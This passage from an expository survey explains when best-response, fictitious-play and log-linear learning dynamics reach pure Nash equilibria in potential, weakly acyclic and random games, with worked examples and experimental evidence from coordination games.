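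The eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine how fast play converges. Misiak and Dziubiński simulated two networks with the same eigenvalues: a star, with a centre linked to four others, and a ring of four with an unlinked fifth player. Near δ = 0.5, convergence was slow in the ring and fast in the star. The formula explains the difference. Once δ exceeds 0.25, the four outer players in the star provide so much that the centre provides nothing. The active players then have no links among themselves, so λ is 0.

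Their simulations show a second cause of delay. A group of players can settle while a neighbour is inactive, and the neighbour may then become active late and unsettle them all.

### Unfair orders and total cost

An order of moves can give every player regular turns and still give some players many more turns than others. *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics* (Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik, 2011) studies how this imbalance affects the players' total cost in congestion games where each resource's cost is a linear function of its number of users. The paper divides play into stretches of T turns, in which each player best-responds at least once and at most β times, so a large β allows a very uneven order.

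At any equilibrium of such a game, the total cost is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible. Reaching an exact equilibrium may take exponentially many moves, but reaching a similarly low cost need not. After about log log n stretches, where n is the number of players, the total cost is at most a constant times β times the lowest possible. Few stretches are needed because each one roughly replaces the ratio of the players' cost to the lowest possible cost with its square root, until the ratio is of order β. For a million players, log log n (to base 2) is less than 5.

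Fairness matters here because in some games the cost stays almost β times too high even after exponentially many best responses. In one construction, a few players take many turns in each stretch and everyone else takes just one. But Fanelli and colleagues show that if all players can choose from the same strategies, the order has no such effect, and the total cost becomes low after about log log n stretches whatever β is.

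### A game where the round-robin never ends

If a game has no potential, the players' improvements can form a loop, and the order in which they revise can determine whether they escape it. Suppose players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, and a referee can let the game run or call it off. If he lets it run, he gets 0. If he calls it off, players 1 and 2 get 0, and he gets 1 if both coins show heads and −1 otherwise. In the only pure equilibrium, both coins show heads and the referee calls the game off.

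Suppose the game is running, both coins show heads, and the players take turns in the order 1, 2, referee. Player 1 is winning and stays, player 2 turns to tails, and the referee sees different sides and lets the game run. In the second round, player 1 turns to tails, player 2 turns to heads, and the referee again sees different sides. In the third, player 1 turns to heads and player 2 to tails, so the coins are back where they were after the first round. Both coins show heads once every two rounds, but always on player 2's turn, so the referee never sees two heads. The cycle repeats forever, even though every player gets a turn in each round.

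Under the uniform draw, the referee eventually gets a turn when both coins show heads. At that profile he and player 2 can both gain, and each is equally likely to move first. One of them moves after 1.5 turns on average. If it is player 2, the coins take another 9 turns on average to return to heads. The expected number of turns E from the starting profile therefore satisfies E = 1.5 + ½(9 + E), so E = 12.

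Heinrich and colleagues give another three-player game with the same contrast. If the players take turns in a fixed cyclic order, play repeats the same four profiles forever, but if the order is random, play reaches the equilibrium.

### Weakly acyclic games

The referee's game, like the version of matching pennies in which players may pocket their coins, is weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile some improvement path leads to an equilibrium. In a finite game, this is exactly the condition under which random moves reach an equilibrium with probability one from any starting profile, if each mover is drawn uniformly and picks a better response at random.

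1. From each profile, choose a shortest improvement path to an equilibrium. Let D be the length of the longest of these.
2. On each turn, the players take the next step of the chosen path with probability at least 1/(nk), if no player has more than k strategies. The lottery has to pick the right player out of n, and he has to pick the right strategy out of fewer than k.
3. From any profile, the players therefore reach an equilibrium within D turns with probability at least q = (1/(nk))ᴰ, which is greater than zero.
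4. The chance that they fail in m successive stretches of D turns is at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows. So they reach an equilibrium with probability 1, and once there nobody moves.

The condition is also necessary. If no improvement path leads from some profile to an equilibrium, players who start there and make only better responses, one at a time, cannot reach one. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) notes that the condition is both sufficient and necessary.

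The proof gives a very loose bound on the expected time. In the referee's game every player has two strategies, so each step has probability 1/3, and the profile farthest from an equilibrium is five moves away. The bound is therefore 5 × 3⁵ = 1,215 turns, while the actual expected number from the worst starting profile is 24.

A weakly acyclic game has a function that Milchtaich calls a weak potential. At every profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one improving move raises this function, though others may lower it. Minus the length of the shortest path of improving moves to an equilibrium is always a weak potential. In the referee's game, it is −1 when the game is running and both coins show heads. The referee's move raises it to 0, and player 2's move lowers it to −4.

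Milchtaich also shows that a finite game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a priority rule under which all improvement paths are finite. Such a rule forbids some improving moves but always allows at least one unless the players are at an equilibrium. Here, all improvement paths are finite if the referee moves before the others whenever he can gain.

Milchtaich's congestion games with player-specific payoffs are weakly acyclic. So are finite games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves, even if some players decide at more than one point.

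Choosing who moves next is not always enough. Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, give this game:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: C | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

From (T, L), best responses lead to (M, L), (M, C), (T, C) and back to (T, L). Only one player can gain at each of these four profiles, so players who always choose best responses stay in this cycle whatever order they move in. They can leave it through a better response that is not a best response. At (T, C), player 2 can gain 2 by choosing L or 1 by choosing R. If he chooses R, player 1 replies with B, and (B, R) is an equilibrium. Players who choose at random among their better responses leave the cycle with probability ½ each time round.

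### Random games with three or more players

Researchers draw games at random to find out how common these difficulties are. In the standard model, every payoff comes independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. A large game of this kind has a pure equilibrium with probability close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Heinrich and colleagues proved that the round-robin almost always fails. For n players with k strategies each, let q = kⁿ⁻¹, the number of combinations of strategies that a player can face. If n is more than 2, the probability that best responses in a fixed cycle reach an equilibrium is at most

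6n · √(log q) / √q.

For ten players with ten strategies each, the probability is less than 1%. It goes to zero as the number of players grows, or as at least two players get more and more strategies.

This is because the play is deterministic. Once a player faces a combination he has already faced, he makes the same choice and everything from then on repeats. The chance of finding an equilibrium on any one turn is about 1/q. By the reasoning behind the birthday paradox, the first repetition comes after something like √q rounds, so the chance of finding an equilibrium before then is roughly 1/√q, apart from smaller factors.

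Under the uniform draw, by contrast, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* that, with many players and two strategies each, random-order best responses reach an equilibrium with probability close to 1 if there is one. They also allowed ties, and found that if two payoffs coincide with probability α, a game with N players has about (1 + α)ᴺ equilibria. For example, if a fair coin flip sets each payoff to 1 or −1, α is ½, and a game with 20 players has about 3,300 equilibria.

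Heinrich and colleagues conjectured that this success extends to games with more strategies, and their simulations supported the conjecture even for fairly small games. They also tried intermediate orders for three players, in which a random sequence of turns repeats forever. With longer sequences, play reached a pure equilibrium more often but took more turns to get there.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof for many players. In the paper, a game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best-response paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity. Among n-player games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the fraction that are not connected is at most e^(−cn), for some constant c > 0, as long as the number of strategies per player is small compared with √(n/log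 n). The argument for weakly acyclic games applies to connected games, so best responses under the uniform draw reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

The proof uses the fact that in a game with many players, most profiles have many arrows in and many arrows out. If each player has two strategies, about half the players at a typical profile would gain by switching, so about half the arrows at that profile lead out of it and about half lead into it. This creates so many routes that nearly all profiles can reach one another, and the few unusual ones, including the equilibria, are connected to the rest.

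Games with a potential, by contrast, are extremely rare. When all but two players' choices are fixed and those two have two strategies each, the four resulting profiles form a square. The four arrows between them can point in 16 ways, two of which form a loop, as in matching pennies. Each square has a 1/8 chance of containing a loop, and a game with many players has very many squares. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the fraction whose best responses contain no loop is at most e^(−cn2ⁿ), for another constant c > 0.

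Hart and Mas-Colell prove that with four or more players, no rule by which each player looks only at his own payoffs and the current profile can guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Consider a loop in which exactly one player wants to move at each profile. Every other player is content and can't tell whether anyone else wants to move. He must stay, because the profile could be an equilibrium and the rule has to keep the players at an equilibrium once they reach it. The players therefore never leave the loop. Johnston and colleagues show that such traps are exceptions when there are many players.

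With a fixed number of players, the share of games with a pure equilibrium that are not connected does not fall to zero as the number of strategies grows. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, found that it tends to about 1.3% for three players and about 0.002% for four.

A game that is not connected may still have one equilibrium that is easy to reach, so these figures overstate the failures. In the limit, the number of equilibria that every non-equilibrium profile can reach and the number that almost none can reach are independent Poisson variables. For three players, their means are about 0.992 and 0.008. So in about 0.5% of the three-player games with a pure equilibrium, every equilibrium is one that almost no profile can reach. In those games, random-order best responses from a typical starting profile fail to reach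 an equilibrium. The conjecture by Heinrich and colleagues is therefore slightly too strong if the number of players stays at three.

### Random games with two players

With two players, the order of moves hardly affects best-response dynamics. After one player has best-responded, only the other can have anything to gain, so drawing the next mover at random only adds turns in which nothing changes. Heinrich and colleagues show that in random games, taking turns and drawing the mover uniformly at random have the same probability of reaching a pure equilibrium, about √(π/k) if each player has k strategies and k is large. That is 18% for 100 strategies and 1.8% for 10,000, although about 63% of the games have a pure equilibrium.

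Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, counted the loops in which the players get stuck. When each player has k strategies and payoffs are independent, there are about ½ log k loops on average, counting an equilibrium as the shortest possible loop. For k = 10,000, that is about five. The longest loop has length of order √k. The same holds for zero-sum games, except that these almost never have a pure equilibrium when k is large. In symmetric games, where both players face the same payoffs with the roles exchanged, the average number of loops is about ¾ log k. If both players always receive the same payoff, the game has an exact potential and every loop is an equilibrium, of which there are about k/2.

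In games with random payoffs, players are more likely to reach an equilibrium if they accept any improvement than if they insist on the best one. *When "Better" Is Better Than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) studies play in which a randomly chosen player switches to a random better response. If each player has k strategies, play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e, up to an error of order 1/k. This is also the probability that an equilibrium exists, so when k is large, players almost always find one if there is one. A player who only makes best responses has a single way to leave a profile, so play that enters a cycle never leaves it. A player who accepts any improvement usually has many ways out, as in Apt and Simon's game.

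In large random two-player games, a little common interest also makes players who take turns best-responding very likely to reach an equilibrium. *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) starts with independent payoffs and then, at each profile separately, replaces player 2's payoff with player 1's with probability p, so that p = 1 gives a game of common interest. For every fixed p > 0, the probability that the players reach an equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of strategies grows, whereas for p = 0 it tends to 0.

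The contrast comes from the chance of reaching an equilibrium on each turn. A player who best-responds chooses the highest of k payoffs. If the other player receives the same payoff at that outcome, it is probably among his highest too, so the other player has about an even chance of having no better move. The chance of reaching an equilibrium is therefore about p/2 on an early turn, however large k is, whereas with independent payoffs it is only 1/k. With a million strategies and p = 0.01, the players have about a 1 in 200 chance on each turn, and it would take on the order of 1,000 turns for them to begin repeating themselves.

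For p = 1, the average number of turns tends to e − 1 (about 1.72), which agrees with Durand and Gaujal's formula for random potentials when there are two players.

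## What happens when players move at the same time?

Suppose the three drivers all start on road B and revise at the same time. Each pays 6 and would pay 1 alone on road A, so all three move to A, where each pays 3. Each would now pay 2 alone on B, so all three move back. This cycle repeats forever, with P alternating between −12 and −6. If one driver starts on A and the other two on B, those two move to A and the same cycle begins. The drivers avoid the cycle only if they start at an equilibrium.

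This rule is called simultaneous best response. The proof that improvements must stop doesn't cover it, because the change in P equals a mover's gain only if the others keep their strategies. When players i and j switch together, P changes by

gᵢ + gⱼ + I,

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gains each would make by switching alone, and I is the amount by which one player's switch changes the other's gain. For the drivers, I is −3 for every pair who leave the same road together. When all three go from A to B, each expects to gain 1, but there are three pairs, so P changes by 3 − 9 = −6. If two players don't affect each other, I is zero and they can safely move together.

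### Two players

*General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games* (Bosshard, 2016) gives a small example. Both players receive the number in the cell, so that number is also the potential.

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 0 | 2 |
| **Player 1: b** | 3 | 1 |

From (a, a), both players switch to b, and from (b, b) both switch back to a, so play cycles between these two profiles. The equilibria are (a, b) and (b, a), and from either profile in the cycle, play would reach one of them if only one player switched.

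When both players reply at the same time in a finite two-player potential game without ties, they end in a cycle of length one or two, as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove. Player 1's choice in round 1 is a reply to player 2's starting choice, player 2's choice in round 2 is a reply to that, and so on. The players would follow this same chain of replies if they took turns and player 1 went first. A second chain starts with player 2's choice in round 1. Each chain stops at an equilibrium because the game is a finite potential game. If both chains stop at the same equilibrium, so does play. If they stop at different equilibria (x, y) and (x′, y′), play combines one strategy from each chain and alternates between (x, y′) and (x′, y), and every two-cycle arises this way.

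They also show that in large games with random potentials, as in Durand and Gaujal's model, the cycle nearly always has length two. For any probability ε between 0 and 1 (here ε is not a payoff threshold), if there are enough strategies, play reaches a two-cycle within

log ε / log(3/4)

steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01 this is about 16 steps. The chains usually stop much sooner. After j moves, the current potential is the highest of about j times as many draws as the next player is about to examine, so he finds something better with probability 1/(j + 1). A chain therefore makes at least k moves with probability about 1/k!, which for six moves is 1 in 720. Since such a game has many equilibria, the two chains are unlikely to stop at the same one.

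In simulations, most two-player games without an exact potential also ended in a two-cycle if the players' payoffs were closely correlated. With 50 strategies per player, a correlation of 0.9 was enough for at least 90% of games to end this way, and with 500 strategies, 0.75 was enough.

### Three or more players

With three players, each replies to two others who are also moving, so play no longer splits into separate paths in which one player moves at a time. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated three-player games with 50 or 100 strategies per player and four-player games with 50, using samples of 1,000 games. When the payoffs were identical or closely correlated, simultaneous best response nearly always reached an equilibrium, with a success rate they describe as approaching one for three players and "very high" for four. With three players, 50 strategies and a correlation of at least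 0.9, play took fewer than 100 steps.

They have no proof for three or more players, and the three-driver example shows that the result can't hold in every game. Convergence is also easier with random potentials than on a road, where all drivers face the same costs and so tend to make the same move.

### Inertia

A simple remedy is for players to be a little reluctant to move. Suppose that in each round every player who could improve stays put with probability ρ, where 0 < ρ < 1, and otherwise switches to a better response. The players decide independently. In a finite exact potential game, they then reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1:

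1. If the profile is not an equilibrium, some player can improve. With n players, the probability that he moves and everybody else stays is at least (1 − ρ)ρⁿ⁻¹.
2. Such a move is an ordinary improvement. If no improvement path has more than L moves, L rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium when exactly one player moves in each.
3. From any profile, the players therefore reach an equilibrium within L rounds with probability at least q = ((1 − ρ)ρⁿ⁻¹)ᴸ, which is greater than zero.
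4. As in the proof for weakly acyclic games, repeated tries then succeed with probability 1.

P may fall many times along the way. The expected number of rounds is at most L/q, which is 128 for the three drivers with ρ = ½. When all three start on B, the actual average is 2.4 rounds.

Swenson, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed Inertial Best-Response Dynamics*, prove a more general version for weakly acyclic games without ties at equilibria. Players don't need to see the current profile and can instead respond to estimates based on past play, as long as they all learn to best-respond to any profile that repeats for long enough.

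Inertia gives every player some chance of moving alone, but a much weaker condition is enough. Bosshard presents a theorem by Coucheney, Durand and colleagues about rules that draw a random group of players each round and let all its members best-respond together. If best responses are always unique, such a rule reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every finite potential game if and only if it is separable, meaning that the players can be listed so that each belongs to some possible group whose other members all come earlier in the list. For example, the groups {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} are enough, although only player 1 ever gets a turn alone. Separability is enough because the first player in the list who can improve belongs to a possible group whose other members have nothing to gain by moving. When that group is drawn, only he moves, and P rises.

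If no player ever moves alone, play may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose each of n players chooses a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime larger than n. Let h be the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by p, and let every player's payoff be −h. Any player's best response is to lower his own number by h, counting around from 0 to p − 1, which makes the remainder zero. If m players do this together, with m between 2 and n, the new remainder is that of (1 − m)h, which is zero only if h was already zero. With three players all moving together and p = 5, the remainders run 1, 3, 4, 2 and back to 1, so cycles can be longer than two steps.

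### How reluctant should players be?

The proof allows any ρ between 0 and 1, but a poor choice can make the wait for an equilibrium very long. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) studies a game where people in a network each choose black or white and receive 1 for every neighbour with the same colour. The potential is the number of links between people with the same colour. In each round, each person who could improve by switching does so with probability p = 1 − ρ.

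If nobody has more than d neighbours and p is less than 1/d, then on average less than one of a mover's neighbours moves in the same round. The potential therefore rises on average, and the expected number of rounds is at most on the order of

m / (p(1 − pd)),

where m is the number of links between people who disagree at the start. With d = 10, p = 0.05 and m = 500, this is about 20,000 rounds.

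If p stays fixed while the number of neighbours grows, the expected time can grow exponentially. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, and each person is linked to everybody in the other group. Two thirds of the first group are white, and two thirds of the second are black. With p = ½, half of the white majority in the first group switch to black, leaving that group one third white and two thirds black. The opposite happens in the second group, so the groups have swapped colours and are as far from agreement as before. Random deviations from these proportions will eventually break the pattern, but they get smaller as the groups get larger.

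### Random clocks

Players without a common schedule may also overlap by accident, because working out a best response takes time. Durand, Garin and Gaujal (2018), in *Efficiency of Best Response Dynamics with High Playing Rates in Potential Games*, give each player a private clock that rings at random times. When it rings, the player spends time δ computing a best response and then switches to it. If another player's clock rings during that time, that player responds to a profile that is about to change, and P may fall. The players still reach an equilibrium with probability 1, because a long enough run of turns without overlap eventually occurs.

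The question is how fast the clocks should run. Let λ be the average number of rings per unit of time, counting all n clocks. Every player needs at least one turn before anyone can be sure of an equilibrium, and it takes about n log n / λ on average until all the clocks have rung. Faster clocks shorten this wait but make overlaps more common, since a turn overlaps with probability 1 − e^(−δλ). For random potentials and the best choice of λ, *Distributed best response dynamics with high playing rates in potential games* shows that for large n the average time lies between

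δn log n / log log n

and about 1.78 times as much. (The two-page version by Durand and colleagues has larger constants and the same growth.) In simulations with up to 250 players, the process was fastest when about 78% of turns overlapped.

A round-robin needs about 1.78n turns in random potential games, so it would take about 1.78δn time. Random clocks need no schedule, but according to the formulas they would take three to five times as long for a million players.

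### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, all players move at once, but each responds to the others' whole history instead of their latest choices. Each player assumes that every opponent randomises with the frequencies of that opponent's past choices, and plays a best response. George Brown proposed the process around 1950. Berger (2005) points out that Brown's original version updated beliefs in a different order from the modern one, and that the original order allows a very simple proof of convergence in ordinal potential games without degenerate ties.

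Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* that the frequencies of past play in fictitious play approach the set of equilibria, which may be mixed. The result holds for every finite game that has the same best responses, including to mixed strategies, as a game in which all players have identical payoffs. This includes every finite exact potential game.

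The process works because the steps get smaller: after t rounds, a new choice shifts a player's past frequencies by only about 1/t. Each round raises the expected value of P under these frequencies by about 1/t times the players' expected gains, and the interaction between their moves reduces that increase by at most a constant times 1/t². The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite and the sum of 1/t² is finite, so if the expected gains stayed above some fixed level, the expected value of P would grow without limit, which is impossible because P is bounded. The gains can't keep returning to that level either, because they change slowly enough that each return would add at least a fixed amount to the expected value of P.

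However, the frequencies can approach an equilibrium even if the players never play one. Suppose the three drivers start on B, and let f be the share of past rounds each has spent on A. A driver's expected cost is 1 + 2f on A and 6 − 4f on B, so he prefers A when f is below 5/6. If the drivers break ties alike, all three always make the same choice, and in the long run they take A in five rounds out of six and B in the other. Their frequencies approach a mixed equilibrium in which each driver independently takes A with probability 5/6 and has an expected cost of 2.67. But each driver's realized cost is 3 or 6, with an average of 3.5, compared with 2 at a pure equilibrium. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* cites an example by Fudenberg and Kreps to argue that convergence of beliefs is the wrong standard for such games.

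Inertia helps here too. Swenson and colleagues show that if players have inertia and give more weight to recent rounds, play itself settles at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost every potential game.

### How slow fictitious play can be

Monderer and Shapley's theorem sets no limit on the number of rounds. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed two-player games in which it is enormous. This is their game with four strategies each, where both players receive the number in the cell:

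| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive numbers form a spiral from 1 to 7. If the players start at 1 and take turns best-responding, they reach 7 in six moves. Under fictitious play they follow the same spiral, but a player switches to the next strategy only after it has made up for all the rounds in which its payoff would have been zero. If ties always go to the new strategy, the players spend 1, 1, 4, 15, 76 and 455 rounds on the first six cells and reach 7 in round 553.

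If each player has n strategies, getting close to an equilibrium from that corner takes at least on the order of 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ rounds, however the players break ties. For n = 20, this expression is about 3 × 10³⁰.

Fictitious play can be even slower with more players. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with n players, two strategies each, and a path of profiles in which a single player's switch can lead to another profile on the path only if it is the next or the previous one. With three players, LLL, LLR, LRR, RRR, RRL is such a path. Every player's payoff is the profile's position on the path, or 0 if the profile is not on it. Fictitious play spends at least (k − 1)! rounds on the k-th profile. The longest such paths have a length proportional to 2ⁿ, so the number of rounds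 is at least the factorial of a number proportional to 2ⁿ.

The same paper studies more gradual rules, in which players favour strategies that have done well so far but keep randomising. If the adjustments are small enough, the expected value of P never falls, even though everyone adjusts at once. But these rules can also take exponentially many rounds, because here too new payoffs have to outweigh a long history.

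*On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2017) shows that when players adjust continuously, fictitious play converges at an exponential rate in almost every potential game and from almost every start. In the discrete process, round t shifts the frequencies by 1/t, so continuous time corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds, and an exponential rate becomes an error that shrinks like 1/t. This is compatible with the lower bounds because the rate describes the final approach to an equilibrium, and in the spiral nearly all the rounds pass before that approach begins.

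## Which of several equilibria is reached?

Suppose one player in the stag hunt hunts stag and the other hunts hare. The stag hunter earns nothing and would gain 3 by switching to hare. The hare hunter earns 3 and would gain 1 by switching to stag. Whoever moves first decides the outcome, because neither hunter can gain by switching after that. If a fair draw picks the mover, they are equally likely to end up hunting stag together or hare together. The hare equilibrium maximises P, but it is no more likely here, because a player who can gain will move whether the gain is 1 or 3.

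### Basins of attraction

If players take turns in a fixed order and always best-respond, the starting profile determines where they stop. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting profiles that lead to it. When player 1 goes first in the stag hunt, each of the two equilibria has a basin of two profiles.

Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, worked out the average size of the basins in large random games. Two players have K strategies each, chance ranks all the profiles by potential, and the players take turns best-responding from a random start. Such a game has about K/2 equilibria. For large K, the probability that play ends at one of the xK equilibria with the highest potential is

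(1 − √(1 − 2x)) · exp(√(1 − 2x)), for x between 0 and ½.

With K = 1,000 there are about 500 equilibria. Play reaches one of the 50 with the highest potential about 13% of the time, and one of the top 250 about 59% of the time. The average rank reached is about 218, compared with 250 if the equilibrium were chosen uniformly at random. On average, best responses lead to an equilibrium near the top of the ranking from about 2,700 of the million profiles, and to one near the bottom from about 1,000. Best responses therefore reach equilibria with high potential more often, but they reach the maximiser less than 0.3% of the time.

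### Log-linear learning

Players who never make mistakes stay at the first strict equilibrium they reach. Players who sometimes make mistakes can leave it again, and over a long time they visit every profile. In log-linear learning, each turn goes to a player drawn uniformly at random, who picks strategy x with probability proportional to

exp(uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ)/τ).

The number τ > 0 measures the noise. If τ is close to zero, the player almost always best-responds, and if τ is very large, he chooses almost at random. This rule is the logit response that Candogan and colleagues studied in near-potential games. Blume brought it into the study of games between neighbours in 1993. According to his 1995 paper *Population Games*, this way of modelling choice goes back to Thurstone's work in 1927.

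In a finite game with an exact potential, the long-run probability of each profile s is proportional to exp(P(s)/τ). The proof takes three steps.

1. Player i's payoff is P + Wᵢ, and Wᵢ doesn't depend on his own choice. The factor exp(Wᵢ/τ) therefore cancels, and he picks x with probability exp(P(x, s₋ᵢ)/τ)/D, where D is the sum of exp(P/τ) over all his strategies.
2. Let s and t be two profiles that differ only in player i's strategy, so that D is the same at both. Suppose the players are at each profile with probability exp(P/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability that they are at s and move to t on the next turn is then

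   (exp(P(s)/τ)/Z) · (1/n) · (exp(P(t)/τ)/D).

Swapping s and t leaves this unchanged, so moves from t to s are equally likely. This is called detailed balance.
3. Since the flows between every two profiles cancel, the probabilities stay the same from turn to turn. Noise makes every profile reachable from every other, and a player may also keep the same strategy, so the Markov chain has only one such distribution and approaches it from any start.

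In the stag hunt, P is 0 when both hunt hare, −2 when both hunt stag, and −3 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for the hare equilibrium, e⁻⁴ for the stag equilibrium, and e⁻⁶ for each of the other two outcomes, so the hunters are at the hare equilibrium about 98% of the time and at the stag equilibrium about 2% of the time. As τ falls to zero, the share of the hare equilibrium rises to 1. In the three-driver game, P has three maximisers and noise doesn't favour any one of them, so each driver is alone on road B equally often.

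The result depends on the kind of mistake players make. Suppose a player best-responds with probability 99% and otherwise tosses a coin to pick a strategy, however much payoff a mistake would lose. In the stag hunt, a single mistake is then enough to leave either equilibrium, and mistakes are equally likely at both, so the hunters spend equal time at each. Under log-linear learning, mistakes are much rarer at the hare equilibrium, because a hunter loses 3 by switching away from hare and only 1 by switching away from stag.

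In large groups, the two rules give the same result for this game. If each of 100 people hunts with everyone else in turn, stag is a best response only if more than three quarters of the others hunt stag. Leaving the hare equilibrium therefore takes 75 mistakes, and leaving the stag one takes 25. So if mistakes are rare, the group spends nearly all its time hunting hare, even when all mistakes are equally likely.

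### How long the noise needs

Low noise concentrates play on the potential maximiser, but play also takes longer to reach it. The figures below are for hunters who start out hunting stag together.

| Noise τ | Long-run share of the hare equilibrium | Average turns until they first reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | about 9 |
| 0.5 | 98% | about 18 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | about 112 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9999% | about 44,000 |

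For small τ, the wait is close to 2·exp(1/τ) turns, where the 1 is the drop in P when the first hunter gives up on stag. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) proves a general version for the mixing time, which is the number of turns until the probabilities are close to their long-run values, whatever the starting profile. Let ζ be the deepest dip in P that players can't avoid on the way from some profile to another that is at least as high. As τ shrinks, the mixing time grows roughly like exp(ζ/τ).

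The depth of this dip depends heavily on who plays with whom. Suppose 20 people all start on stag, and each hunts with every other person in turn. The first to switch to hare loses 19, and P falls by a total of 55 over the first five switches before it starts to rise. If the 20 people instead stand in a ring and hunt only with their two neighbours, the first to switch loses 2. Each of his neighbours would then earn 6 from hare and 4 from stag, so they gain by switching too, and every later switch along the ring raises P. With τ = 0.5, exp(ζ/τ) is about 55 for the ring and about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for the fully linked group.

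Hare can even spread without noise. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, places players on a grid where each has four neighbours, and they best-respond in random order. If hare is the best response whenever at least one neighbour hunts hare, as it is when the payoff to hare is 3.2 instead of 3, then two neighbouring hare hunters are enough to convert a whole finite grid. A single hare hunter converts it with probability 4/5, because hare dies out only if he gets a turn before any of his four neighbours does.

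Blume points out that the selection result fails if the noise fades too quickly. If the noise doesn't fade, play never settles, and hunters with τ = 0.5 go back to hunting stag together about 2% of the time. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) accepts that play doesn't settle and proposes the long-run distribution itself as the solution of a game whose players have limited rationality or knowledge.

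When there are many profiles, the players may spend little time at the one with the highest potential, because every profile gets some weight. Suppose 20 players have two strategies each, and everyone receives 1 at one particular profile and 0 at the other 1,048,575. With τ = 0.1, the good profile has 22,026 times the weight of any other, but the players are there only 2% of the time. With τ = 0.05, they are there 99.8% of the time.

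Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, calculate how low the noise must be and how many turns are enough for the expected value of P to come within ε of its maximum. This number of turns grows as a power of 1/ε but exponentially with the number of players. They note that some exponential growth is unavoidable in general if there is no fast algorithm for finding a near-maximiser, which is NP-hard.

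Convergence is fast if the noise is large. Auletta and colleagues show that the mixing time is of order n log n if τ is more than n times the largest change in P that one player can cause. But P then varies by less than τ across all profiles, so a profile with the highest P is less than e times as likely as one with the lowest.

### Do people play the maximiser?

Economists tested this with the minimum-effort game before anyone had the theory in mind. Each of n players chooses an effort xᵢ from 1 to 7 and receives

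a · min(x₁, …, xₙ) − b · xᵢ, with a > b ≥ 0,

plus a fixed sum. Any common effort is an equilibrium, because a player who raises his effort alone pays for it without raising the minimum, and one who lowers his effort loses a and saves only b for each unit. The potential is a · min(x₁, …, xₙ) − b · (x₁ + … + xₙ). At a common effort of x it equals (a − nb)x, so it is highest at x = 7 if nb is less than a, and at x = 1 if nb is greater than a. The players themselves would all be best off at 7 in both cases.

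Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published their experiments in 1990, and Monderer and Shapley compared the results with the potential.

| Players n | a | b | Efforts that maximise P | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 20 cents | 10 cents | 1 | over three quarters chose 1 by the end |
| 14 to 16 | 20 cents | 0 | 7 | 96% chose 7 by the end |
| 2, randomly matched | 20 cents | 10 cents | any common effort | efforts varied widely |

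Monderer and Shapley noted that the prediction fits, but warned that this might be a coincidence. The first two cases are weak tests. When effort is free, choosing 7 can never hurt a player, so we can predict that choice without using the potential. In the first case, a group of 14 or more is likely to include someone who chooses a low effort, and players who respond to the last round's minimum will then lower their own effort.

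Goeree and Holt (2005) designed a sharper test in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. Students in pairs each chose an effort between 110 and 170 and received, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort. The cost c was ¼ in some sessions and ¾ in others. Changing c between these values doesn't change the equilibria or the best responses, so a theory based on those alone predicts no difference in effort. But the potential is maximised when both students choose 170 if c = ¼, and when both choose 110 if c = ¾.

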